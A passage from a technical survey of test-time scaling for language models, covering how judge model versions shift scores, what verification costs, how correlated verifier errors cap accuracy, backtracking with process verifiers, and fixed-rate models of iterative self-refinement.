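A judge's scores often differ more between versions than between repeated calls to the same version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the Portuguese essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points out of 1,000, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest change was a 19-point drop from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. The two Sonnet versions correlated about equally with human scores, at 0.51 and 0.53, so the 133-point shift could not be detected from these correlations.

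Zhang and Yang asked whether changes like these affect only the average. They had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score research proposals and compared which proposals each version placed in its top 30%. Even a single version ranks the proposals differently when it scores them again, so the last column shows how much the difference between versions exceeds this variation.

| Judge | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% replaced | Beyond same-version variation |
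|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The Gemma judges had nearly the same average, but the new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. It was also better at separating clean proposals from flawed ones. Even an upgrade that improves an evaluator can therefore make every error rate measured with the old version out of date.

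Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the number of defects it listed distinguished clean proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the model did not have this problem when it reviewed code.

What a new version does to best-of-n depends on the kind of change:

- **Every score moves by the same amount.** Best-of-n returns the same answer as before, and the pairwise error of Sriraman and Block stays the same. The squared error of Huang and colleagues can rise, which makes their bound worse but not the selection. If scores go up, a fixed acceptance threshold will let through more wrong answers, but resetting it repairs this.
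- **The order of answers changes.** Best-of-n may return different answers, and both kinds of error have to be measured again. No formula that converts old scores into new ones can recover the new order, because two answers with equal old scores may have different new ones. The new judge must score the answers itself.
- **Most answers receive the same score.** Best-of-n then comes close to picking at random. Among the proposals scored by Mistral-Small 3.2, 86% of pairs were tied. If answers to one prompt tied as often under the judge but never in true reward, the pairwise error would be at least 43%. The win-rate bound would then guarantee nothing for three or more draws. Re-measuring reveals the failure, but the developer needs another judge or another prompt.

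Even a uniform shift does harm if two versions of the judge each score part of the same pool. Zhang and Yang measured a shift of 0.73 standard deviations between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on research proposals. Suppose a base model's answers have Gaussian scores, and a new judge is stricter than the old one by this amount. If each judge scores four of eight equally good answers, best-of-8 returns an answer scored by the old judge about three quarters of the time.

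A small set of answers with known quality can correct much of a shift in an evaluator's average score. Sunkavalli found that a correction based on 100 human-scored essays reduced the apparent 133-point decline between the two Sonnet versions to almost zero. Across all judges, the typical error in individual scores fell only from 191 to 160 points, because the correction does not affect disagreements about particular essays.

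Zhang and Yang likewise found that recalibration reduced disagreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 about which proposals passed a cut-off, from 33% to 19%. For the Qwen and Gemma judges, a linear conversion from old to new scores explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

Detecting a change can take only a few essays. Re-scoring 20 with both versions was enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. Re-scoring requires access to the old version, and one provider withdrew a judge partway through the study. *ROSE* (2026), an evaluation method for database queries, labels each score with the judge model and its release month to handle version changes. It replaces the judge only if a candidate agrees better with a validation set on all four of its measures.

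## What if checking is costly or limited?

Checking a larger pool of answers and averaging a judge's scores over several calls both take more computation. Pass@n ignores this computation. Huang and colleagues count a draw and its score as a single expense, so their measure can't be used to choose between drawing a new answer and checking an old one again. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives a simple formula that counts them separately, in which n answers take n × (computation per draw + computation per check), plus the overhead of coordinating the calls.

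### What a check costs

Checking an answer can take anywhere from almost no compute to more than generating the answer takes. The table gives the compute for one check as a fraction of the compute for generating one answer.

| Check | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test suite | 0% | assumed by Iyengar |
| Small scoring model, one pass | 2% | calculated by Montgomery and colleagues |
| Call to a judge model | 100% | assumed by Iyengar |
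| Reasoning judge, one pass | about 155% | calculated by Montgomery and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned verifier that writes out its reasoning | 200% | token limits set by Singhi and colleagues |

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, counted arithmetic operations for 32 answers from a 32-billion-parameter model to problems from AIME2025, a mathematics competition. Their scoring model has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs a single number for each answer, while their reasoning judge is as large as the model that wrote the answers and writes a long analysis of each one. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, allowed their verifier twice as many tokens as an answer. Iyengar assumes that running tests uses no resources, which is reasonable if a suite runs in a second, but not if every run has to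 build a large program first.

None of these papers accounts for the cost of a human review or a laboratory experiment. When such a check costs far more than generating an answer, the number of checks limits success. If a model is right 20% of the time and an expert can review only three of its ten answers, chosen at random, the chance of finding a right one is 49%, while pass@10 is 89%.

When checking is expensive, using a cheap filter first can save a lot. Suppose one answer in five is right, and an expert review is always correct but costs as much as 50 draws. Reviewing every answer until one passes takes an average of five draws and five reviews, which together cost as much as 255 draws. Adding a filter that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones raises the average to 5.6 draws but cuts reviews to 2.3, so the total falls to about 122. If reviews were free, the filter would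 only increase the number of draws needed.

*CoBa* (2026) generalises this idea to a sequence of verifiers, each of which is stronger than the last but uses more of the budget. The first counts how often each final answer occurs. At every step, a policy chooses what to do next with the remaining budget. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) also divides the check into parts, so the system must choose which answer, and which of its attributes, to check next.

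### Dividing a budget between drawing and checking

Singhi and colleagues studied the case in which one model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, both writes and checks the answers. If each check is λ times as long as an answer and every answer gets k checks, the total cost is proportional to

n × (1 + λk)

Majority voting needs no checks, so its only computation is generating the n answers. With answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 128 MATH problems, best-of-n with 32 checks per answer matched majority voting using a quarter as many answers. But at λ = 2, each checked answer takes 65 times as much computation as an unchecked one. Counting all computation, best-of-n first matched majority voting with 8 times as much, and it needed 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. The verifier helped most on hard problems, where the right answer is less likely to be the most common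 one.

Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best split at each budget C and fitted power laws to the results. The exponents for MATH are:

| Model and verifier | Number of answers | Checks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | C^0.57 | C^0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | C^0.75 | C^0.32 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | C^0.69 | C^0.43 |

According to the first row, a budget 16 times as large is best used for about 4.9 times as many answers and 2.9 times as many checks per answer. The two exponents must add up to roughly one, because the budget used is close to λnk once there are many checks per answer. The empirical finding is that the number of answers should grow faster than the number of checks per answer.

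In October 2026, Iyengar tested several rules for splitting a budget on problems not used in planning. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the answers, and each check called one of eight judges at random. Budgets ranged from the equivalent of 16 generations per problem to 1,024. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost on average compared with the best split in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
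|---|---|---|
| One judge call per answer | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Nine judge calls per answer | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Exponents 0.57 and 0.39 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Plan based on a labelled sample | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The gains from nine calls on GPQA reported earlier came from comparing equal numbers of answers. Under a fixed budget, using nine calls per answer instead of one leaves room for only a fifth as many answers. A budget of 16, for example, allows one answer instead of eight. But always using a single call isn't the best choice on GPQA either, because when the budget is large enough, extra calls help more than the answers they displace.

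The exponents did well on MATH-500 and less well on GPQA. Iyengar had to adapt them to a different kind of verifier and chose to start from one call at the smallest budget, so the result shows how well the rule transfers and does not contradict the original fits. The near-perfect plan also had the advantage of using 32 labelled answers to each problem in the planning half.

All these results depend on how much compute a check takes. Montgomery and colleagues used a scoring model that took 2% as much compute as generation. They found it worth using at every budget they tried, provided that the choice of answer did not rest on its scores alone. With 32 answers per AIME2025 problem, majority voting solved 66.6% of problems, and selecting the highest-scoring answer solved 60.8%. A combined method, which averaged the scores for each final answer and subtracted a penalty for rare ones, solved 69.1%.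 The reasoning judge did better than such combinations only when the budget exceeded the compute needed to generate about 35 answers.

### Why a second opinion adds less than the first

If a judge accepts a wrong answer 30% of the time and its calls are independent, a majority vote over nine calls accepts it only 10% of the time. But the 30% may be an average over wrong answers that the judge accepts at very different rates. Iyengar gives each answer its own acceptance probability q and assumes that calls are independent only given q. The three cases below have the same false-positive rate for a single call.

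| Wrong answers | One call accepts | Majority of nine accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All have q = 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 30% always pass, the others never | 30% | 30% |
| 40% pass three calls in four, the others never | 30% | 38% |

A majority vote over repeated calls to the judge reduces the chance of accepting a wrong answer that most calls reject, but raises the chance of accepting one that most calls accept.

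Whether extra calls lower the precision ceiling also depends on the right answers:

1. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of right and wrong answers that a majority of k calls accepts. The majority acts as a single verifier with these two rates.
2. On a problem with solve rate p, the odds that an accepted answer is right are therefore p/(1 − p) × T_k/F_k.
3. Going from one call to k calls multiplies these odds by (T_k/T_1) / (F_k/F_1).
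4. The ceiling falls exactly when F_k/F_1 is greater than T_k/T_1, so that the majority increases acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right ones.

The ceiling can rise even when the false-positive rate does, if the true-positive rate also rises enough. In one of Iyengar's examples, very many calls raise the false-positive rate from 47% to 60% and the true-positive rate from 60% to 100%. At a solve rate of 40%, this raises the ceiling from 46% to 53%.

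On MATH-500, the pooled rates meet the condition for harm. Using nine calls instead of one raises the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.03. For a problem with a solve rate of 50%, these changes lower the ceiling from 64.7% to 64.1%. This very small harm disappears in the average over problems. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of them, but the mean stayed at about 72%. The 1.7 points that nine calls lose therefore come almost entirely from having fewer answers to choose from.

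Using different judges does not make their errors independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k votes with this correlation are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.39) independent ones, so nine are equivalent to 2.2, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

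Judging sentence pairs is different from checking solutions. The 100 people also often disagreed, so some shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. However, Kohli found a similar value, 2.0 effective votes, when the task was to choose the better of two model replies.

### When every check must accept

A stricter rule returns an answer only if all k checks accept it. If checks were independent, each would multiply the odds that the answer is right by the same factor, and the share of wrong answers among those returned would fall exponentially. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows what happens when the false-positive rate α varies between wrong answers. If a share p of answers is right and all right answers pass, the share of right answers after k checks is

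p / (p + (1 − p) × m_k)

where m_k is the average of α^k over the wrong answers. The wrong answers that survive the first checks are mostly those with a high α, so later checks remove fewer of them. The table assumes that half of all answers are right, that α is 30% on average, and that two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Checks | Share wrong, if checks were independent | Share wrong, with correlation |
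|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

When checks are correlated, the share of wrong answers falls as a power of k. The mathematics is the same as for pass@n over problems of varying difficulty, with nearly undetectable errors in place of nearly impossible problems. If some errors pass every check, accuracy also has a ceiling. For example, if half of all answers are right and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, no number of checks can raise the share of right answers among those that pass above 91%.

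Adding checks can lower accuracy if right answers sometimes fail. Han gives an example in which a check accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but hardly any right answer passes almost every time. The share of right answers among those returned rises from 69% with one check to 79% with five, then falls to 62% with twenty. With five checks, a system that draws new answers until one passes and stops checking an answer at its first rejection needs 8.7 draws and 19 checks per returned answer, compared with 2.1 of each for a single check.

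Han proposes a simple way to measure the correlation. Collect wrong answers from the model that the system will actually use, and run the verifier twice on each. If a single check accepts a share m_1 and both checks accept a share m_2, the correlation is

(m_2 − m_1²) / (m_1 × (1 − m_1))

For example, m_1 = 30% and m_2 = 15.3% give a correlation of 0.3. A developer who finds a high correlation should switch to a different kind of check rather than repeat the same one. However, two verdicts per answer are not enough to locate the ceiling. In Han's simulations, with five verdicts per answer, errors that always pass looked almost the same as errors that pass 97% of the time, but 50 verdicts were enough to distinguish them.

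So far Han has tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the theory's own assumptions. This shows that the estimators work if the theory is right. To test the theory, one would have to fit it to a few verdicts per answer from a real verifier and predict how many wrong answers survive a longer sequence of verdicts.

### Checks on partial answers

A process verifier scores unfinished answers, so a system can abandon a bad start before generating the rest. How the system distributes its checks can matter more than how many it makes. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), a system that checked every intermediate state used 64 verifier calls per problem and solved 45.0% of MATH-500, while a version with filters and a learned heuristic used 54 calls and solved 51.8%.

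*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses an ideal score called the value of a partial answer, which is the average final reward when the base model completes it. With exact values, a system can choose each next token with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that token times the value of the partial answer with that token added. If the reward is zero or one, this produces exactly the same distribution as drawing complete answers from the base model and keeping the correct ones.

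The savings can be enormous. Suppose the base model writes strings of 100 letters, choosing each letter at random from a, b and c, and a string is right if it contains no c. A string is right with probability (2/3)^100, or about 1 in 400 quadrillion, so best-of-n has no realistic chance of finding one. With exact values, the system never chooses a c and finishes in 100 steps.

Small errors in the values accumulate over the length of the answer. If the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in "a" by 10%, the system picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. All the strings it produces are still correct, but it produces them with the wrong probabilities. The largest difference between the actual and intended probability of any set of strings is about 19 percentage points for strings of 100 letters, 55 for 1,000 and 98 for 10,000.

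Verifier errors can also reduce the reward itself. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reward is the share of ones in a string of zeros and ones, and the intended distribution has 73% ones. The verifier's values are never off by more than a factor of two, but they lag one symbol behind. Because they don't depend on the newest symbol, they can't help the system choose it, and the system produces only 50% ones.

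### What backtracking guarantees

In the second example, the verifier detects a bad symbol one step too late. A system that can go back can still use this information. The method of Rohatgi and colleagues, called VGB, moves through the tree of partial answers as follows:

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. With probability one half, stay at the current partial answer for this step.
3. Otherwise, either add a token or delete the last one. Adding a given token has a weight equal to the base model's probability for it times the value of the extended answer. Deleting has a weight equal to the value of the current answer.
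4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps and return the result if it is a complete answer. If not, run the method again.

The system moves to an overrated partial answer more often, but the answer's higher value also makes the system more likely to leave it by deleting a token. In the long run, these effects cancel out for complete answers, so each one appears in proportion to its base probability times its final reward, regardless of errors in rating partial answers.

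The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues assumes that every value estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and that the final reward is exact. For an answer of H tokens, one run needs on the order of H² × (1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithms, to get as close as desired to the intended distribution. A run may end on an incomplete answer, so the method needs up to about H runs. For 100 tokens, the total is on the order of a million steps, compared with 100 for a system that never backtracks. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a modified version would reduce the total from order H³ to order H².

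The theorem also requires much more access than best-of-n does. The system must be able to have the base model continue any partial answer, read the model's next-token probabilities, and obtain a value for every partial answer it considers. In the simplest version, each step evaluates every possible next token. This is feasible if the verifier is a small network that reads the base model's internal state, as in some of the experiments, but impractical if each value requires a call to a judge model.

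A second theorem assumes only a limit on average errors, not on every error, and does not need an exact final reward. Its guarantee is much weaker. Answers typical of the intended distribution keep at least a certain fraction of their intended probability, but for 100 tokens, errors of a factor of two and a 10% allowance for exceptions, that fraction is only 1 in 192,000. Best-of-n can then select among several outputs of the method, but this again requires an evaluator of complete answers.

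The average in this theorem is taken over partial answers from the intended distribution, which nobody can sample directly. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient method can give a useful guarantee if the process verifier's average relative error is limited only on the base model's own partial answers. Testing a verifier on those answers is therefore not enough to show that it can guide a search.

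The experiments were small. When Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, backtracking matched the intended spread of lengths better than choosing token by token did, with an error of 70 versus 92, but it did not match the spread of data types any better. The implementation also stopped at the first complete answer, which the theorems do not cover. In most of the experiments, the improvements required more computation.

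## Does refinement follow fixed correction rates?

VGB can take back one token at a time, while a refinement loop revises whole answers. Yang and colleagues describe such a loop by how often it keeps right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones. If these rates don't change from one round to the next, measuring one round is enough to predict all later rounds.

### From two rates to a curve

Yang and colleagues call these rates the confidence level, CL, and the critique score, CS. The formula for accuracy follows in three steps:

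1. An answer is right after round t if it was right before and the model kept it, or if it was wrong and the model corrected it. Accuracy is therefore A_t = CL × A_(t−1) + CS × (1 − A_(t−1)).
2. Accuracy stops changing when gains equal losses, which means CS × (1 − A) = (1 − CL) × A. This happens at the limit U = CS/(1 − CL + CS).
3. Subtracting U from both sides of step 1 shows that each round multiplies the distance to U by CL − CS. Accuracy after t rounds is therefore A_t = U − (CL − CS)^t × (U − A_0).

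Suppose a model starts at 60% accuracy, with CL = 0.95 and CS = 0.20. The limit is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and each round closes a quarter of the remaining gap. Accuracy is 65% after one round and 75% after five. Even at the limit, each round changes 4% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right.

The starting accuracy determines whether refinement helps, though it does not affect the limit. With the same two rates, a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round and eventually to 80%. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates how large CS must be for a revision to break even. At a starting accuracy of 75%, it must be 3 times the rate at which right answers are lost, and at 95% it must be 19 times that rate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions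 correctly.

Accuracy before and after a revision is not enough to work out the rates at which a model corrects wrong answers and spoils right ones. Reitich reanalysed a published experiment in which GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 grade-school problems at first and 183 after one revision. The model may have spoiled eight right answers and corrected none of the nine wrong ones, or spoiled 17 and corrected all nine.

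Both rates also depend on the prompt. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), an earlier paper by Yang's group, introduced the two measures and found that prompts that raised one tended to lower the other. If a more critical prompt raised CS from 0.20 to 0.30 but lowered CL from 0.95 to 0.85, the limit would fall from 80% to 67%. When Yang and colleagues added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell with each round towards a limit below its starting point.

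### What has to stay fixed

The formula for a whole dataset uses three assumptions:

1. The model sees the question and its latest answer, but no earlier answers.
2. CL and CS are the same in every round.
3. One pair of rates serves all questions in the dataset.

For a single question, Yang and colleagues infer the second assumption from the first. The inference fails if some wrong answers are easier to repair than others. For example, if arithmetic slips are easier to repair than misreadings of the question, the repair rate falls as the slips disappear. The inference also fails if some right answers are easier to spoil than others.

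For a dataset, CL and CS are averages over questions. CL gives more weight to questions the model currently gets right, and CS to those it currently gets wrong. These weights shift as accuracy changes, so the averages can change even if each question's rates are constant. Yang and colleagues assume that the averages stay fixed, and support this with measurements from one model, Llama3-8B.

### What the experiments tested

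Yang and colleagues tested eight models, the strongest being GPT-4 Turbo, on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge. Each loop consisted of five rounds of asking the question again. They estimated the starting accuracy, CL and CS from one revision, and the accuracy curve predicted from these values was close to the measured one.

The five matching points are weaker evidence than they seem. The rates come from the first revision, so the formula reproduces that point almost automatically, and only the next four rounds are predictions. Yang and colleagues judged the fit by looking at the plots. They also tested only some of the 64 combinations of model and dataset, and compared all eight models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Each question has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers to the same question cannot differ in how easy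 they are to correct.

They also tested three corollaries:

- The final accuracy does not depend on the starting accuracy. Yang and colleagues set Llama3-8B's initial answers to be right 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the time, and accuracy always converged to the same value.
- Accuracy converges faster when CL − CS is smaller. Llama3-8B, which had the smaller difference, came closer to its limit in five rounds than Qwen2.5-7B.
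- With a perfect verifier, which makes CL equal to 1, accuracy approaches 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated the verifier by never letting a right answer change, and the predicted curve again fitted well.

### Two constructed examples

Two invented datasets show how differences between questions affect the formula. In both, each question has its own constant rates, so the only false assumption is that all questions share the same pair of rates.

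In the dataset with hopeless questions, revision never corrects the answers to half of the questions, and it corrects each wrong answer to the others with probability 0.5 per round. All answers start wrong, and revision never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The first round corrects a quarter of the wrong answers, so the pooled rates are CS = 0.25 and CL = 1.

| Revisions | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy | True repair rate in this round |
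|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 38% | 17% |
| 3 | 58% | 44% | 10% |
| 4 | 68% | 47% | 6% |
| 5 | 76% | 48% | 3% |

With a fixed correction rate, predicted accuracy keeps rising to 100%, but true accuracy never exceeds 50%. As with pass@n on problems of mixed difficulty, the easy cases are solved first, leaving the harder ones.

In the dataset with opposite trends, the model starts with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. On half of the questions, it always keeps a right answer and repairs a wrong one with probability 0.5. On the other half, it keeps a right answer with probability 0.5 and never repairs a wrong one. In the first round, the pooled rates are 0.75 for keeping a right answer (CL) and 0.25 for repairing a wrong one (CS). The formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays at 50%, and it does, because the gains on one half equal the losses on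 the other. But by the fifth round CL has risen to 0.98 and CS has fallen to 0.02, so a correct prediction of accuracy doesn't prove that the rates are constant.

The limit can also be too low, although Yang and colleagues call it an upper bound. Suppose that in the dataset with opposite trends, the repairable questions all start wrong and the others still start at 50% accuracy. Overall accuracy then starts at 25%. The pooled rates after one round give a limit of 40%, but true accuracy rises to 50%.

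If each question has its own constant rates and both gains and losses are possible, its final accuracy does not depend on its starting point, and neither does the average across questions. Llama3-8B's convergence from six starting points is therefore compatible with large differences between questions. However, it is evidence against a large group of questions on which the model never corrects a wrong answer and never loses a right one, because those questions would stay right if they started right.

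The perfect-verifier test is more sensitive to differences in repair rates between questions. When no correct answers are lost, these differences always make accuracy rise more slowly than the pooled formula predicts. The close fit suggests that repair rates varied far less in the tested datasets than in the one with hopeless questions.

### Measured differences between problems

On hard problems, the differences can be very large. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, use the same two-rate theory but give each problem its own pair of rates. They tested it on nine AIME problems that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could not solve by majority vote. In each round, the model checked its latest solution and then revised it. They did 64 runs of 80 rounds on each problem and averaged accuracy over the last ten rounds.

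Average accuracy over the nine problems rose from 5% for single attempts to 26%, but final accuracy on individual problems ranged from 0% to 80%. Starting accuracy predicted final accuracy poorly. Two problems on which 7.5% of single attempts succeeded ended at 40% and 20%, and two on which none of 128 attempts succeeded ended at 25% and 0%. Some problems levelled off within a few rounds, while one was still improving after 80 rounds.

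Under the formula, a final accuracy of 80% means that the model is four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 20%, the ratio is reversed. A majority vote can still find the right answer when final accuracy is low, because wrong answers often differ from each other. Voting over the last ten rounds of all runs gave the right answer to five of the nine problems, including the one that ended at 20%.

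Reitich tested whether pooled rates estimated on some arithmetic problems can predict accuracy on others, using either one pair of rates or a separate pair for each of five levels of complexity. Unlike in ordinary refinement, the model Mistral solved each problem again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2.

| Test problems | Average error, one pair | Average error, separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix of levels | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
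| One level at a time | 7.1 points | 3.8 points |

With the original mix of problems, errors at different levels partly cancelled, as did the gains and losses in the dataset with opposite trends. Pooled rates measured on one mix may not hold for another. Separate rates help only if a developer can tell the groups apart. On GSM8K, Reitich tried features such as question length, but they separated the rates only weakly.

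### Errors that survive earlier rounds

Several studies suggest that repair gets harder in later rounds. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then made almost no further progress, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round, to 68% and 61%. If DeepSeek had kept correcting 20% of its remaining errors each round without undoing any corrections, it would have corrected 49% of its original errors by the third round.

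The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can fix an arithmetic slip on review more easily than a wrong approach. This is still a hypothesis because the evidence comes from only three models.

A run that repeats its answers may be less likely to reach a correct one. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) studied models that revised texts to reach an exact length. For 11 of the 12 models, among runs still off target after four revisions, those with more repeated outputs were less likely to succeed by the eighth. The correlation may partly reflect harder texts, but even then, a theory that assigns the same repair rate to all wrong answers can't account for it.

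*Correction and Corruption* also tests whether the next step's result depends only on whether the current answer is right or wrong. Mistral gave a new answer after seeing Llama's solution, then Qwen 2.5 checked Mistral's answers and replaced any answer it judged wrong. If only correctness matters, multiplying the rates of the two steps should give the rates for the whole sequence. Within each set of 600 problems, the calculated and measured rates usually differed by a few percentage points, though one differed by 13. Correctness was therefore a fair summary over two steps, but the experiment does not show how fast the prediction errors build up over five or eighty rounds.

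### When the model sees the full history

When the prompt includes the full history, as in Self-Refine, the chance of repair may depend on all of that history. The accounting in step 1 still works if CL and CS are measured again in each round, but the geometric formula no longer follows.

Keeping the full history of attempts in context can raise the repair rate. Suppose a problem has five possible methods, only one of which works, and each attempt is correctly marked as a success or failure. If the context includes only the latest failure and the model picks one of the other four methods at random, it has a 25% chance of repair in every round, so it repairs a failed first attempt within four revisions 68% of the time. If the context includes every failure and the model picks at random from the untried methods, the repair rate rises from 25% to 33%, 50% and finally 100%, so four revisions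 are always enough.

Real models often make poor use of their failures. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asked them to check these before solving it themselves. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux, Qwen3-32B's accuracy was 71% without earlier solutions, 41% with one wrong solution and 22% with two. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tested only on competition mathematics, lost much less accuracy. A second wrong solution did not always lower accuracy further, but in a separate test that used more wrong solutions, accuracy fell as their number grew.

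Even when models were told that the earlier solution was wrong, their accuracy usually remained well below the level without earlier solutions, so failure to notice the errors does not fully explain the drop. In the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24, Cheng and colleagues found that the expressions in new attempts resembled the structure of the wrong one in the prompt.

Extra material in the prompt can also make a model break correct answers. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Llama broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and Llama's own program, and 100 when it also contained material written by Mistral. A history can therefore change CL as well as CS, and it may also change the evaluator's error rates if the evaluator reads it.

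### Refinement as learning from feedback

A different kind of theory treats refinement as learning from the full history of earlier answers in the prompt. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) study a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input includes a list of earlier answers to one question, each with a reward. They prove that, with suitable weights, the transformer uses this list to improve its next answer.

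In their simplified task, an answer is a vector of numbers and the true answer is a linear function of the question. With two earlier answers, the improvement works as follows:

1. One part of the network, called an attention head, picks out the answer with the higher reward.
2. Another head averages both answers, giving more weight to the one closer to the network's current guess.
3. The network moves its guess in the direction from the average towards the better answer.

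This is one step of gradient descent on a standard loss for learning from rankings. If the earlier answers are 4 and 7, the next guess goes up when 7 has the higher reward, and down when the rewards are in the wrong order. The construction uses N − 1 layers to rank N answers, so a deeper network can use more earlier answers.

The theory needs no constant repair rate, but it makes strong assumptions of its own:

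- Every earlier answer comes with a reward, and the rewards mostly put the answers in the right order.
- Answers are points in a space where the network can move gradually from a worse one towards a better one. A multiple-choice answer has no such space.
- The weights have the required values. The proof shows that such weights exist, not that training a language model on text produces them.

Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on this artificial task. Errors fell as the list of answers grew, and errors were larger when the rewards were random. But the listed answers were generated at random, not by the network in earlier rounds, so the experiment tests learning from feedback but not a refinement loop.

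They tested an actual refinement loop with Vicuna-7B on questions about social bias. Accuracy improved for up to three rounds with correct feedback, but began to fall after about one round when the model used its own feedback. One pair of fixed rates cannot produce a rise followed by a fall when CL is greater than CS, because accuracy then always moves in one direction, towards its limit. Fixed rates that differ between questions can produce this pattern if the model quickly corrects its answers to some questions and slowly spoils its answers to others.

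*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a model that contains several experts, each suited to a different task. The model chooses an expert, answers, receives a reward and then chooses again based on the whole history. Over many rounds, its answers become nearly as good as those of the best expert. The proof again constructs the network by hand and assumes informative rewards, and it doesn't guarantee a good answer if no expert can solve the problem. The network's width also grows in proportion to the number of experts.

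The in-context theories explain how a model could benefit from a record of its failures, while the fixed-rate theory makes numerical predictions from one measured round. Neither explains contextual drag, because the in-context proofs concern a network that uses the feedback correctly, and the fixed-rate theory would need new rates for every history.

### Convergence without correct answers

A third kind of theory leaves out correctness. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) assumes that each revision reduces a text's distance from a fixed point by a constant factor, apart from random variation. Edits then shrink geometrically until only the random variation is left. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found this pattern when GPT-5.5 repeatedly revised abstracts of machine-learning papers.

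The curve has the same shape as the one in the fixed-rate theory, but it measures how much the text changes, not whether it improves. A model can settle on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Shrinking edits are also not firm evidence that different drafts would reach a common fixed point, since one sequence of revisions cannot establish this, as *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* notes. The direct test is to refine several different drafts of the same text and measure whether they become more alike.

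## Does refinement do more than drawing new samples?

Theories that assume fixed correction rates or shrinking edits can describe the final result of a refinement loop, but not whether the loop was worth running. The same computation could have produced new answers to the original prompt, so refinement is worthwhile only if seeing an earlier answer, or feedback on it, helps more than drawing new answers would.

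### What a fair comparison holds equal

A repair rate should be compared with the success rate of new draws on the same failed problems, rather than with the model's average success rate. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard task, a new draw succeeds 35% of the time on average but only 25% of the time after a failure. A revision that repairs 30% of wrong answers therefore beats a new draw, even though 30% is below the average.

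Feedback also uses compute. Suppose a fresh draw solves a problem 20% of the time, and a round of refinement takes one call for feedback and an equally long one for the revision. With a perfect checker, two fresh draws would succeed 36% of the time, so refinement does better only if a round repairs more than 36% of wrong answers.

Each of these controls tests a different explanation for an apparent gain:

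| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Equal token budgets, with feedback included | The method simply used more computation |
| Fresh draws with the same selector | The selector did the work, not the revisions |
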